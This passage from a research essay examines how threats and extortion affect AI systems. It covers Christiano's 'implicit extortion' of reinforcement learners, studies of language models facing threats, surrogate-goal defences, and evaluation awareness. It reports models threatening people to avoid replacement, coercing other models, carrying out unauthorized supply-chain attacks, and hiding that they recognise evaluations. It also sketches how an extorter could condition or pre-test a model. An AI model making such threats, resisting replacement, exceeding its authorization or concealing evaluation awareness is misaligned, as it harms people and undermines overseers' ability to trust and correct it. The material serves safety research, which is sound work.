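Christiano's other argument concerns *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that makes a system more likely to repeat actions that were followed by high reward. Somebody could exploit such a system by asking it for $100 every day and launching a cyberattack whenever it didn't pay. A person would see this as extortion, but the system might only learn that it gets more reward on days when it pays. Christiano calls this *implicit extortion*, because the extorter never has to say what will happen if the system refuses.

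In his example, each attack does $150 of damage, so paying $100 is cheaper for the system. An attack costs the extorter $500, but the extorter rarely has to attack, because once the system has learned to pay, it refuses only when it is trying out alternatives, say one time in ten. Over ten days the extorter collects $900, spends $500 on a single attack and keeps $400. The extorter would break even if the system paid five times out of six.

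Early in training, the system would often refuse, and the extorter would have to launch many attacks. Christiano suggests that the extorter could begin with rewards instead, paying the system $20 for every $10 it sent. Once the system was in the habit of sending money, the extorter could slowly reduce the rewards and increase the punishments.

To learn that giving in encourages extortion, the system would have to connect giving in today with demands that arrive much later, from extorters who had noticed that it gives in. Working out which earlier actions led to a reward is called *credit assignment*, and an ordinary reinforcement learner does it only over limited periods. Here the system adjusts its policy before the bad consequences appear, so it learns to give in before it can learn why that is a mistake.

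A better decision theory wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because even an updateless agent has to recognise extortion before it can refuse it. Suppose a rival secretly organises a smear campaign every time a company changes its product. An AI advising the company sees only that people get angry after each change, so it may reasonably recommend fewer changes. Christiano thinks this problem affects any system that learns what tends to follow its actions without understanding why, and that people are vulnerable too, although vindictiveness gives them some protection. He doesn't consider it an existential risk.

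Punishment can make a trained AI system more likely to comply even if the threatener simulates no copies of it. If a developer trains the system on the experience of many instances, and a threatener can lower the reward of those that refuse, each punishment makes every future instance more likely to comply, whether or not any instance considers that it might be a copy. If the threatener instead runs copies on its own hardware and punishes those that refuse, this doesn't change the original's training, so the original learns nothing from it. The threat can then influence the original only if the original understands the message.

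### How language models respond to ordinary threats

No one seems to have published an experiment that tests how a language model responds to a threat to punish simulated copies of it. The closest evidence comes from experiments on how models respond to ordinary threats, how they play games against similar players, and whether they suspect that their surroundings are simulated.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios containing ordinary threats for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In preliminary runs, some models never gave in to threats. Others gave in too easily, and even strong models were often just as likely to give in to a pointless threat, such as a threat to waste money baking pineapple pizzas,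 as to a harmful one. Neither group seems to have weighed the loss from refusing against the loss from complying. The models were old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so newer ones may well respond differently.

Oesterheld and colleagues wanted to test a defence called a *surrogate goal*, so they then changed the prompts to make the models' answers more varied and to stop the models giving in to pointless threats. A surrogate goal makes an AI care about something harmless as much as it cares about what a threatener would normally attack. For instance, an AI might object to the threatener burning $100 as strongly as to the threatener spending $100 to hurt the AI's owner. The threatener can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the AI refuses, the threatener burns the money and hurts nobody else.

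Telling a model to adopt such a goal worked poorly. It worked much better to have a model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and answer the translation in a fresh conversation. Additional training worked about as well, but it had more effect on how models responded to burning money when there was no threat.

A similar goal might protect simulated copies, if the threatener believed that the target had it. The target would care as much about the threatener burning 100 as about the punishment of a thousand copies. This wouldn't make the target less likely to give in, but no one would suffer if it refused.

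The experiment also shows how easily a threatener could test a language model before sending a threat. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times and counted how often the model gave in. Anyone with access to the same model, and to the instructions and history the target was given, could do the same. Because models usually choose their words partly at random, the threatener would learn only how often the model complies.

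In *AREG*, Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim tested how well models resist persuasion by having them try to talk one another out of money. A model's skill at persuading correlated only weakly (0.33) with its skill at resisting. Asking for verification was a good defence, though Wei Dai's puzzle suggests that it could backfire against a threatener that can commit itself.

In experiments, models have more often made threats than received them. Fortune (2025) describes Anthropic's experiments in which models threatened people to avoid being replaced, and made more sophisticated threats when they had access to company data. CaML's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* tested how a manager model treated a subordinate model that refused a task. Results differed sharply between developers, and Anthropic's models didn't make threats there. Neither study measured whether the target of a threat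 would give in.

### How they treat players like themselves

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the token game between an agent and its copy. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level.

Six models never cooperated at 0% similarity and always did at 100%, and they reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, even at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated seven times out of ten at 80% similarity, then less often, and finally not at all. (With only ten answers, seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.)

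The models' written reasoning helps explain the difference. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's decision as something it couldn't influence, as a causal decision theorist would. Other models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as them, and usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. By this reasoning, giving up the token in the token game is better whenever similarity is above 50%.

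A model that reasoned about threats in this way, and cared about its copies, would comply even if the copies threatened with punishment were fairly dissimilar to it. In the running example, it would comply if its choice determined the answers of 10% of them. But the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't show whether a model cares about its copies, or whether it would fear being one. Gemini and Claude models also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, which suggests that a bluffer might not need to prove much.

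We can learn less about threats from Newcomb-like questions than one might hope. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding, from tests of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models view evidential decision theory more favourably. On DTBench, a set of questions about such problems, the correlation between understanding the theories and rejecting causal answers was 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also includes a decision theory evaluation.

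Evidential and updateless agents respond differently to blackmail, but Newcomb's problem doesn't distinguish them. Only a few of DTBench's questions do, among them versions of Soares and Fallenstein's message about a scandal. Models usually say they prefer functional or updateless theories when researchers ask them directly, but this doesn't establish what they would do if threatened. Their answers can also depend on wording. In an informal test, Anthropic's Fable took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way, and only one when told to ignore what philosophers think.

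### Whether they suspect a simulation

Models often wonder whether their surroundings are real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, put models in simulated computer environments and analysed their written reasoning. In a majority of samples, most of the models considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra described the services as real more often than as simulated. The institute's *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) found that Astra often called the same target real at one point and simulated at another, and sometimes attacked a target after describing it as probably real. Written reasoning may also miss some suspicions, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 doesn't always say so when it recognises that it is being evaluated.

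Suspecting that GitHub is fake is different from suspecting that one is a copy of an AI that is using the real GitHub, and the two suspicions may even have opposite effects on behavior. The institute thinks Astra's suspicions may have contributed to some of its unauthorized attacks, and a model that believes its targets are fake has less reason to worry about damaging them. To take the threat seriously, a model would have to believe both that its surroundings might be fake and that refusing could still hurt it.
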